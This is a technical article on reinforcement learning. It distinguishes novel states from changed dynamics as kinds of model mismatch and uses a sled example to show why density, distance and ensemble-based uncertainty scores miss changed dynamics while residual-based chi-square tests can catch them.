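# Novel states and changed dynamics as two kinds of model mismatch in reinforcement learning

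## Two ways a learned model of the environment can stop matching it

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step, the agent is in a state *s* (for example, the positions and speeds of the robot's joints), takes an action *a*, and reaches a next state *s′*. The triple (*s*, *a*, *s′*) is called a transition. The environment's dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

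An agent rarely knows this rule in advance, so many systems use a learned dynamics model, a function (usually a neural network) that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher et al., 2023) describes the usual way to train one, which is to record transitions while the agent acts and choose the parameters θ of a function f_θ to minimize the total squared error, Σ‖f_θ(sₙ, aₙ) − sₙ₊₁‖². In the paper's own version, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each feature of the next state, so the model also estimates how much the next state will vary around its prediction. In both versions, a good fit means only that errors are small on average for the recorded states and actions, under the dynamics that held during recording.

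Safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep agents from doing harm, relies heavily on learned models because a model lets an agent reject a dangerous action before taking it. Khan and Šiljak (2026) list several such methods in *Nothing to Disagree About*. MOReL ends a simulated run with a penalty once the run leaves the region where the model is considered reliable, MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, and a safety filter blocks actions whose outcomes it cannot certify.

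Stronger safety guarantees depend more on the model. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, distinguish methods that encourage safe behaviour from methods that satisfy a safety constraint with a set probability or at every step. The latter come mostly from control theory, rely on a model of the dynamics, and work only in fairly low-dimensional problems. Their theorems include assumptions about the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves a high-probability safety result on condition that the learned models are well calibrated, meaning that the true next state stays within a fixed multiple of the models' own uncertainty. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the policy is safe for every dynamics function consistent with the data so far, but the guarantee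 does not cover a true function that has since changed to one outside that set. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) builds an allowance for model error into the safety constraint. Other methods avoid the dependence, such as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which learns the task policy under a safety filter without an explicit dynamics model.

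### Covariate shift and conditional shift

The probability of meeting a particular transition splits into two factors:

p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

A learned model can stop matching its environment when either of two things changes. The first is how often each combination of state and action occurs, which depends on where the agent starts and how it behaves. The second is the dynamics, which determine what happens after the agent takes a given action in a given state.

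Covariate shift is a change in p(s, a) while P(s′ | s, a) stays the same. Conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, is a change in P(s′ | s, a) itself, or changed dynamics. Both definitions come from supervised learning, where a model predicts a label y from an input x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the first as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, and the second as the reverse. For a dynamics model, x is the pair (s, a) and y is the next state.

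Covariate shift is often harmless. If an agent only spends more time in states that the recordings cover well, the model remains as accurate there as before. Problems arise in novel states, which the recordings cover thinly or not at all. Conditional shift can make the model wrong in any state, however well the recordings cover it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest shift for any learner, because the relation between inputs and labels can change arbitrarily, and a model can learn the new relation only from new labelled examples. In most supervised problems, someone has to supply those labels, but an acting agent gets them automatically one step later, because the label is the state it ends up in.

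Under the strict definition of conditional shift, p(s, a) stays fixed. In practice it rarely stays fixed for long, because an agent whose actions have new effects soon reaches new states.

### A sled at two speeds

Take a sled that coasts over flat ground and loses 10% of its speed at every step. The state is the speed, and the action is always "coast". The training data hold 100 single steps that start at 2 m/s, all ending at 1.8 m/s, and none that start at 5 m/s. After training, the friction either stays as it was or rises so that the sled loses 30% per step. (Friction belongs to the rule here, though one could also count it as a part of the state that the sled has no sensor for.)

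| | Friction unchanged: 10% lost | Friction raised: 30% lost |
|---|---|---|
| **2 m/s, in the data 100 times** | The sled slows to 1.8 m/s, as predicted. Nothing goes wrong. | The sled slows to 1.4 m/s. The prediction is still 1.8, wrong by 0.4 in a familiar state. |
| **5 m/s, never in the data** | The sled slows to 4.5 m/s. The prediction is an extrapolation and may or may not come close. | The sled slows to 3.5 m/s. The prediction extrapolates from a rule that has itself expired. |

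At 2 m/s, the model has plenty of data, but all of it was collected before the friction increased. Another thousand records from the old surface would reduce the uncertainty in the prediction of 1.8 without reducing its error.

At 5 m/s with the old friction, the rule is unchanged, but the data do not determine it. "Multiply the speed by 0.9", "subtract 0.2 m/s" and "the answer is always 1.8 m/s" all fit the 100 records, but at 5 m/s they give 4.5, 4.8 and 1.8 m/s. A model that happened to learn the first rule would predict perfectly at a speed it had no data for. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) allows for this case, in which an agent is in unfamiliar territory but its transitions remain predictable, and tests a separate score for it that measures only how unusual the state and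 action are.

In the last cell, suppose the model subtracts 0.2 and predicts 4.8, but the sled slows to 3.5. Someone who knows the old friction can divide the error of 1.3 into 0.3 from bad extrapolation and 1.0 from extra friction. The training data alone don't allow that division, because they are equally consistent with a world in which nothing changed and sleds have always lost 30% at high speed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove more generally that where deployment inputs fall outside the region that training covered, the usual measure of conditional shift can take any value, because the training distribution leaves the old rule undefined there.

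Their remedy is to pair each deployment input with training inputs, nearby ones where possible, and compare the outcomes within each pair. This gives a definite number for every deployment input, which suits their purpose of bounding a model's error after a shift. But it would be misleading as a test of whether the friction changed. The only training speed to pair with 5 m/s is 2 m/s, so the outcomes differ more if the friction stayed the same (4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7 m/s) than if it rose (3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7 m/s).

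Both mismatches make controllers perform worse, at least in simulation. In their 2024 paper, Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to carry a box to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. With a box 20 times heavier, a change in the dynamics, it succeeded in 82 episodes and had a dangerous drop in 30. With a box of normal weight that started near the edge of the table, a position it never had in training, the arm succeeded in 89 episodes and had a dangerous drop in 12.

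### When only the sensors change

An agent relies on sensor readings, which can change even when the physics does not. Khan and Šiljak illustrate the difference with a robot that has a camera. A slippery floor changes how objects move, whereas new lighting changes only how they look. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, simulate several such sensor faults, including random noise, a sensor stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant and a slow drift.

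This third case needs its own place because a sensor fault can imitate either of the other two. Give the sled a speedometer that multiplies by 2.5. At a true 2 m/s it shows 5.0 and then 4.5, just what an honest speedometer would show at a novel speed with the old friction. If the speedometer instead adds 3 m/s, it shows 5.0 and then 4.8, and the ground seems to have become slicker. And if it starts to under-read by 22% between two readings, it shows 2.0 and then 1.4, which for that one step is identical to raised friction. (The next reading gives it away: 1.26, a loss of 10% again, where real friction would have brought the sled to 0.98.)

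Sensor faults and changed dynamics can also occur together. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice corrupts the camera images and makes the road slippery.

### What the literature calls these cases

The terms in use are inconsistent. Nasvytis and colleagues call a change in the dynamics a "semantic" anomaly and a change in the observations a "sensory" one. Hodge and colleagues use the same terms, classing new tyre friction as semantic and a switch from day to night as sensory. Neither term covers a sled that merely goes faster than before. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the distinction between novel states and changed dynamics, with its "state-based"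 and "environment-based" cases. But its state-based class is somewhat wider than novel states, because it includes well-explored states whose outcomes are inherently random.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) causes more confusion, because different papers apply it to different subsets of the three cases. Haider and colleagues complained in 2023 that the field had no common understanding of it and proposed reserving it for changes in the dynamics, but the field did not adopt that definition. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) counts a deployment as OOD when any part of the loop between agent and environment differs from training, and its benchmark includes noisy sensors, displaced states and altered dynamics under that one label.

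| Work | Novel state | Changed dynamics | Changed observations | What "OOD" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | no term | dynamics-injected anomaly | sensor-injected anomaly | both kinds of anomaly |
| Haider and colleagues, 2023 | no term | semantic perturbation | covariate shift | changed dynamics only |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | no term | semantic anomaly | sensory anomaly | both, as "generalized" OOD |
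| Haider and colleagues, 2024 | lack of exploration | change in the environment | no separate term | any situation absent from training |
| Prashant and colleagues | state-based OOD | environment-based OOD | part of environment-based OOD | all three |
| Mittag and colleagues, *OOD-RL-Bench* | regime switch (displaces the recorded states) | dynamics scaling | state noise, feature dropout, delay | all three |

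The term "covariate shift" also needs care, because several of these papers use it for sensor noise. That usage comes from image classification, where darkness changes the picture but not the correct label. For a dynamics model, the label is the next sensor reading, so a faulty sensor changes both the input and the label. When the speedometer adds 3 m/s, for example, the relation between one reading and the next changes, even though the sled and the ground have not.

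Even a single paper can use one label for both kinds of mismatch. In their 2024 experiments, Haider and colleagues call both the heavy box and the box near the table's edge "semantic perturbations", although only the heavy box changes the dynamics. When a detector's results are averaged across both kinds, good performance on one can hide poor performance on the other.

### How detectors are scored

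A detector scores each step or episode and raises an alarm when the score reaches the alarm threshold. Designers normally set the threshold using fault-free runs, since they cannot know in advance what the faults will look like.

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms, so papers often report the rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty cases.

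AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It can be calculated without choosing a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether any threshold would be usable.

A detector can do fairly well on one of the last two measures and badly on the other. On the heavy box, the prediction-based detector that Haider and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.78, but to catch 95% of the heavy-box steps, it would also have raised an alarm on 87% of the normal ones. The labelling probably accounts for some of this, because every step of a heavy-box episode counted as faulty, including those before the gripper touched the box.

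AUROC figures from different papers are not always comparable. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. If a score drops when a fault appears and its AUROC is 0.2 by the usual convention, they report 0.8.

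## What density, distance and ensemble disagreement can register

An agent that plans with a learned model needs some way to tell when to distrust it. Most methods use an input-based score, which the agent can compute from the state and action alone. The score may measure how densely the training data cover that state and action, how far away the bulk of the data lies, or how much several trained models differ in their predictions. These scores usually rise in novel states, but they don't rise when the dynamics change in a familiar state, as a short proof shows.

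### Why changed dynamics leave the score where it was

Call the score g(s, a), and suppose the function g stays fixed after training. A transition has probability p(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a), and the alarm goes off when g exceeds a threshold c. The alarm rate is therefore the sum, over every s, a and s′, of

p(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) · 1[g(s, a) > c]

The last factor equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on s′. For each pair (s, a), the sum over s′ therefore involves only the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which add up to 1 under any dynamics whatever. That leaves the sum, over every s and a, of

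p(s, a) · 1[g(s, a) > c]

The dynamics do not appear in this expression. The same argument holds for continuous states, with integrals in place of the sums. If the agent visits the same states and takes the same actions as before, the alarm rate is the same before and after the change, at every threshold. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 5% of the steps on a newly slippery floor, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Neither more training data nor a better density estimator would help, because the proof assumes only that g is fixed and takes only s and a as inputs.

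Changed dynamics soon alter which states the agent visits, so an input-based score can react late and indirectly, once the agent reaches novel states. Suppose the sled's records included complete coasts from 2 m/s to a standstill. On the rougher ground, the sled slows to 1.4 m/s, then 0.98, then 0.69. The data cover all these speeds, so the score stays low until the sled stops, although the model's prediction is wrong at every step. The indirect reaction can also be in the wrong direction. In a camera-based simulation by Khan and Šiljak, ensemble disagreement fell when the floor became slippery.

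The proof also assumes that *s* contains no information about earlier outcomes. Some models take the last several observations as their state, so their input contains evidence of how the environment has been responding, though they may not use it.

Khan and Šiljak say it is well understood that a density estimate misses a change in the conditional distribution. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which studies ensembles that forecast El Niño, says that ensemble uncertainty in supervised learning also cannot detect a shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

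### Four scores and what goes into them

In the table, x stands for the pair (s, a), and x₁, …, xₙ are the pairs in the training data.

| Score | Formula | Do the recorded outcomes enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (low density means novel) | (1/n) Σ κ(x − xᵢ) | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)] | No |
| Gaussian-process variance | k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | largest ‖fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)‖ over all pairs of models | Yes, through the training of each fᵢ |

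Kernel density estimation puts a small bump κ on every training pair and averages the bumps. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from the training mean m in units of the data's spread, given by the covariance matrix C. If the starting speeds in the sled's records had varied around 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a speed of 5 m/s would be 30 standard deviations from the mean and a speed of 2 m/s would be at zero, on either surface. Designers often apply both scores to the internal features of an image network instead of the raw state. Khan and Šiljak point out that this makes no difference here, since a change in friction doesn't change the image.

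Measuring ensemble disagreement requires several models fitted to the same data. Where data are plentiful, they constrain the models to similar predictions, but elsewhere the models extrapolate differently. If three models each learned a different one of the rules that fit the sled's records, their predictions would agree perfectly at 2 m/s and differ by up to 3 m/s at a speed of 5 m/s. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues used the formula in the table for *MOReL* (2020). Other work uses the variance or standard deviation of the predictions, and the choice seems to matter little. When Khan and Šiljak computed a spread measure and the largest pairwise gap on the same simulated runs, the two measures ranked the runs almost identically (rank agreement 0.993).

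Many papers treat ensemble disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would reduce. But the label "epistemic" doesn't reliably indicate what a score can detect. *TRIAGE* (2026), on robotic manipulation, computes what it calls an epistemic signal by comparing the ensemble's average prediction with the transition the robot then observes. This signal is a residual, the difference between the predicted and observed next states. Because it uses the observed next state s′, the proof does not apply to it, and it does respond to changed dynamics.

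### Why observed outputs are absent from the Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process models an unknown function f by treating the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, which is high for similar inputs and low for dissimilar ones. Many safety proofs rely on Gaussian processes, and their variance can be derived exactly.

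Let each recorded output be yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise has variance σ², and let the model start from an average of zero everywhere. The task is to predict f at a new input x. Take a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, wᵀy, as the prediction. Its expected squared error is

E[(f(x) − wᵀy)²] = k(x, x) − 2wᵀkₓ + wᵀ(K + σ²I)w

Here K holds the covariances between the training inputs, and kₓ holds those between x and each training input. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ. With these weights, the prediction μ and its error variance are

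μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²ₙ(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

The outputs y appear in the prediction and nowhere in the variance.

That calculation averages over outputs that have not arrived yet, but observing them cannot change the variance, however surprising they are. With the best weights, the error f(x) − wᵀy has zero covariance with every recorded output, and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. Learning the outputs therefore gives no information about the size of the remaining error. This is correct under the model's assumptions, but it goes wrong when one of them fails, namely that the same f produced all the data and will produce the next outcome.

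People who plan experiments have long used this property. *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Azimi, Jalali and Fern, 2011) computes how much a measurement would reduce the variance elsewhere before it is taken, to help decide which experiments can run in parallel. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) concludes from the same property that, for a fixed kernel and noise level, a rule that picks the next measurement by variance alone cannot find the regions where the function varies most.

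### The sled with numbers

Let the Gaussian process model the sled's change in speed over one step. Before any data, the standard deviation is 1 m/s at every speed. The kernel is k(v, v′) = exp(−(v − v′)²/2), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the 100 recorded outcomes now scatter around 1.8 m/s instead of all landing on it. (Their average change is still −0.2.)

All 100 records start at 2 m/s, so every kernel value among them is 1, and the variance formula at that speed reduces to

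1 − n/(n + 0.01) = 0.01/(n + 0.01)

With n = 100 the standard deviation is 0.010 m/s. At 5 m/s the kernel value with each record is 0.011, so the data barely reduce the initial uncertainty and the standard deviation stays at about 1.0 m/s. The standard deviation is about a hundred times larger at the speed with no data, as a designer would want.

After the friction rises, the model's standard deviation is still 0.010 m/s, but its error at 2 m/s is 0.4 m/s, or 40 standard deviations. With 10,000 old records instead of 100, the standard deviation would be 0.001 m/s and the error would still be 0.4 m/s.

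### Adding data that contradict the old data

So far the model has not changed since training. Suppose the agent now records 10 passes on the rougher ground, with an average change of −0.6, adds them to the original 100 and refits the model. Ideally, the contradictory evidence would make the model less certain.

The Gaussian process's variance falls to 0.01/110.01, a standard deviation of 0.0095, while its prediction moves only from −0.20 to −0.24. In a bootstrap ensemble, by contrast, each member trains on its own random resample of the 110 records, drawn with replacement, and predicts the average change in that resample. The spread of these predictions grows from 0.0100 to 0.0145. The table shows the same calculation for larger numbers of new records.

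| New records added to the 100 old ones | Predicted change (m/s) | Error of the prediction | Gaussian-process standard deviation | Bootstrap spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.0095 | 0.0145 |
| 45 | −0.32 | 0.28 | 0.0083 | 0.0175 |
| 100 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0071 | 0.0158 |

The Gaussian process assumes a fixed noise level of 0.1 and treats every record at 2 m/s as another measurement of the same fixed quantity, so its variance shrinks with each record, whatever the record contains. The bootstrap assumes no noise level, and its spread comes from the scatter in the data. One resample may contain 7 of the new records and another 13, and each extra one lowers that member's average by about 0.004 m/s, so the members disagree somewhat more than before.

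Refitting the noise level removes the difference. The 110 records have a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.1, and a Gaussian process with that noise level has a standard deviation of 0.0145 at 2 m/s, the same as the bootstrap spread. Observed outputs can thus affect the variance through the model's settings, which is why Bånkestad and colleagues state their result only for fixed settings. But the larger noise level describes the records badly, because they form two clusters, around −0.2 and −0.6, with little in between. *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) warns that practitioners often assume Gaussian errors where this is wholly inappropriate, and that standard Bayesian updating is not the best way to learn from data when the model is misspecified.

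The bootstrap spread never exceeds about 0.018 in this example, while the error is more than ten times as large in every row. The spread measures how precisely the records determine their own average, which here mixes two surfaces and is wrong for both. Many ensembles would show even less spread than the bootstrap. The members in MOReL differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, but they all train on the same full dataset. If members like these were trained to convergence on all 110 records, they would all predict very nearly −0.24.

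Discarding the 100 old records would solve the problem in this case. The Gaussian process would then predict −0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03. But someone has to know that the old records are out of date, and the variance doesn't show this.

### Guarantees that bound the error by a multiple of sigma

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the calibration condition behind many safety proofs as

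‖f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)‖ ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a)

for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here μₙ and σₙ are the model's prediction and uncertainty after n measurements, and βₙ is a constant that does not depend on the state.

Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If this number falls at every step within a region bounded by one of its level curves, the system stays in the region and eventually reaches the goal. The true next state is unknown, so the algorithm computes the highest Lyapunov value in the interval μₙ ± βₙσₙ and certifies the region only if that value is low enough. In their simulation, an inverted pendulum never fell over while the algorithm was improving its controller.

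The certificate depends on μₙ and σₙ, and neither changes when the dynamics do. Suppose the sled must still be moving at 1.5 m/s or more after one step to cross a gap. With β = 3, the model's interval for the average outcome is 1.77 to 1.83 m/s, so a safety check approves the run. On the rougher ground, the sled slows to 1.4 m/s, which is too slow to cross. Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because the same β applies everywhere. Covering the error at 2 m/s would take β = 40, which at 5 m/s would give an interval of ±40 m/s, and the check would reject every run there.

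The need for one fixed function comes from the mathematics behind β. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove a bound of this kind for what they call a "fixed but unknown" function, with

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B limits how rough the function can be, R is the noise level, γ measures how much information the measurements so far could have carried, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. No term stands for change over time. Their proof splits the model's error into two parts. One comes from noise in the measurements. The other is the gap between f at the new input and a weighted combination of f at the old inputs, and the proof can bound that gap only because the same f appears on both sides. If the measurements came from f_old and the next outcome comes from f_new, the bound becomes

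|f_new(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |f_new(x) − f_old(x)| + β σ(x)

For the sled at 2 m/s, the added term is 0.4. More data from the old surface can shrink σ but not the added term.

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, bound the model's error when the dynamics drift from one episode to the next. Their bound is the familiar βσ plus a second term, which is the total change in the dynamics over the training episodes multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of those episodes. They note that the Gaussian-process variance does not capture this second part of the error. To get a guarantee, they assume a limit on the total change, and in practice that limit has to come from outside the model.

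They also use the bound on prediction errors to derive one on performance. Its uncertainty term depends on the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), since some policies visit better-covered states than others, so an agent can lower this term by staying in familiar states. The drift term is a worst-case allowance that contains no information about where the dynamics changed. It is the same for every policy, so avoiding uncertain states does not reduce it.

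The same assumption is common in safe Bayesian optimization, which tunes a system by trial and error while trying to avoid unsafe settings. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) notes that such methods typically ignore changes over time. In *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022) use a violated bound as evidence of change, but checking for a violation requires the observed output.

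### MOReL and MOPO

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying new actions. A policy trained inside a learned model tends to find situations where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, discourage the policy from entering those situations, and they made model uncertainty a standard tool in the field.

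MOReL divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. In theory, a pair counts as known if the model's predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to lie within a distance α of the true one. The distance is total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Whenever a simulated run reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large negative reward. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its value in the real environment by at most

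2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors in the starting states. R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ (unrelated to the γ in the previous formula) is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count.

In practice nobody can compute the distance to the true dynamics, so the implementation trains four models and treats a state-action pair as known if their largest disagreement is below a threshold. This test misses changed dynamics. At 2 m/s, the sled's old and new outcome distributions, centred on 1.8 and 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, have a total variation distance of 0.95, but the four models still agree, so the pair counts as known. With γ = 0.99, the bound is useless once α passes about 0.01, because it then allows an error as large as the whole range of possible returns.

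Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the hard boundary with a penalty, so a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. The agent trains on the reward

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. If u really is an upper bound everywhere, and λ is set as the theory prescribes, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its return in the real environment.

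In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in the ensemble, not to the disagreement between the models. Yu and colleagues state that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, though it worked well enough in their tests. For the sled at 2 m/s it would be about 0.1, the ordinary scatter of the outcomes. Under the Wasserstein distance, one of the distance measures in their theory, the true error is close to 0 before the friction rises and 0.4 afterwards, so 0.1 is a valid upper bound only on the old surface. Retraining on the mixture with 10 new records would raise the estimate to about 0.15, but the error would still be at least 0.36.

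It would be unfair to call this limitation a defect of either method, because both were designed to learn a policy for the environment that produced the recordings and were tested in that environment. The risk comes from reusing the same score to decide whether a deployed robot's model is still reliable. Both methods still appear in recent work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents MOReL as the canonical method of its type. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO's penalty in its original form, but notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings include it.

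### What the scores do well

The evidence for these scores is much better in novel states. The clearest case in *MOPO* is a simulated four-legged robot that was recorded running straight ahead and then had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The dynamics were the same, but the new task required states outside the recordings. The method with an uncertainty penalty scored 2,531, above the best recorded run (2,312), while an otherwise similar method without the penalty averaged 14. On a second task, in which a two-legged runner had to jump, the averages were 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it.

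Ensembles show the same strength outside reinforcement learning. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) used an ensemble to correct gyroscope errors. The variance among its members was low under normal conditions and rose as the perturbations got stronger, with very little overlap between normal and perturbed values. The El Niño study likewise found that ensemble uncertainty reliably rose when simulated climate change shifted the inputs in ways that damaged the forecasts. It adds that this uncertainty predicts how much better the whole ensemble does than a single member, which is different from predicting a single member's error.

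That distinction matters far from the data, where no observations constrain the models' predictions and the models may share a mistake. If every model of the sled had learned to subtract 0.2, all of them would predict 4.8 m/s from a speed of 5 and be wrong by 0.3 with no disagreement. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranked the prediction errors of five models that work on image features. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random, which is too close to zero to show any relation. Adding a separate score for distance from the training data improved the overall ranking.

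A large distance from the data does not always mean that a prediction is wrong. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a model's error does not necessarily grow as a simulated run drifts away from the recordings. The uncertainty penalties it compared were better at detecting inaccurate predictions than unfamiliar inputs, which is more useful for a planner, but accuracy here is relative to unchanged dynamics. Bånkestad and colleagues show that Gaussian-process variance tends to be higher at the edges of the permitted range than in the interior, even with similar amounts of data nearby, because no data can lie beyond the edge. An alarm based on this variance would go off too readily at, for example, the top of the sled's speed range.

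The great advantage of all these scores is that a planner can compute them before the agent acts. It may compare thousands of imagined action sequences before taking a step, and it needs an estimate of the model's reliability for each of them. As Khan and Šiljak note, a residual is available only after the agent has taken the step. An imagined step has no observed outcome to compare with the prediction, and if a real step ends in a collision, the comparison comes too late to prevent it. In the sled example, the planner can learn that the model is unreliable at 5 m/s before anyone pushes the sled that fast. At 2 m/s on the rougher ground, the first sign of a problem is the speedometer reading of 1.4 m/s after the push.

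## What comparing predictions with observed outcomes can register

Once the sled has slowed to 1.4 m/s, the agent can compare that speed with the predicted 1.8 m/s and find an error of 0.4 m/s. This comparison uses the outcome, which no input-based score does, so the proof about input-based scores doesn't apply to it.

### Raw residuals, normalised residuals and likelihoods

Let μ(s, a) be the model's prediction and σ(s, a) the standard deviation it predicts for the outcome. Monitors commonly use one of three scores:

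- raw residual: r = s′ − μ(s, a)
- normalised residual: z = r / σ(s, a)
- log-likelihood of the transition, for a Gaussian prediction: −½z² − log σ(s, a) − ½ log 2π

For the normalised residual to work, σ has to cover every source of difference between outcome and prediction when the dynamics haven't changed, including random noise and the model's own uncertainty. In the sled's Gaussian process, σ² is the noise variance (0.1²) plus the Gaussian-process variance, so σ is about 0.10 m/s at a speed of 2 m/s and about 1.0 m/s at 5 m/s. The model has no data near 5 m/s, so its prediction there is 5.0 m/s, based on its starting assumption that the speed won't change.

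The table gives the size of each residual for the average outcome. Noise moves individual outcomes by about 0.1 m/s either way.

| | Observed | Predicted | Raw residual | σ | Normalised residual | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, old friction | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 m/s, raised friction | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.0 | −6.5 |
| 5 m/s, old friction | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
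| 5 m/s, raised friction | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The raw residual responds to both mismatches. Any threshold low enough to detect the rougher ground at 2 m/s would also be exceeded at 5 m/s on the old ground, where the dynamics haven't changed. The normalised residual separates the two cases. It is 4.0 on the rougher ground but only 0.5 at 5 m/s, because the model's predicted error was already about 1 m/s at that speed, for which it had no data. The log-likelihood drops in both cases, because of the −½z² term at 2 m/s and mostly because of −log σ at 5 m/s, so a low likelihood alone doesn't show which mismatch caused it.

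In the last row, the friction has risen, but the normalised residual is only 1.5, which is not unusual. So the normalised residual reveals changed dynamics only where there is enough data to keep σ small.

### The chi-square test

A normalised residual z counts as evidence of mismatch when z² is larger than a correct model would usually produce. If the model is right and its errors are Gaussian, z is a standard normal variable and z² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sets its alarm threshold at the value that z² would exceed with a chosen probability if the filter were well calibrated. That value is 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 15.1 for one false alarm in 10,000 steps.

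For the sled at 2 m/s with raised friction, z² is 15.8, which just exceeds the stricter threshold. A correct model would produce a value at least that large about 7 times in 100,000. At 5 m/s, z² is 0.25 with the old friction and 2.2 with the raised friction, and a correct model would exceed these values 62% and 14% of the time. For a state with d variables, the test compares rᵀS⁻¹r, where S is the predicted covariance matrix, with a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom.

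*Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau, 2026) extends the test to whole trajectories. It splits each residual into noise, the effect of changed dynamics, the Gaussian process's own error and the error from giving the process a noisy state as input. Under the paper's assumptions, only changed dynamics shift the mean of the residual. The other three parts average zero and contribute to the covariance matrix. The method uses this matrix to normalise the trajectory's residuals, then compares the sum of their squares with a chi-square distribution.

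They tried the test on two simulated systems. For a pendulum with a shifted force, at a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detection rate was about 60% using the first 10 steps of a trajectory and fell to about 45% using 20 steps. The altered force had a noticeable effect only between steps 8 and 11, so the later steps added noise to the total but hardly any evidence. On a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the change had its largest effect between steps 15 and 18, and using 20 steps gave a detection rate of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

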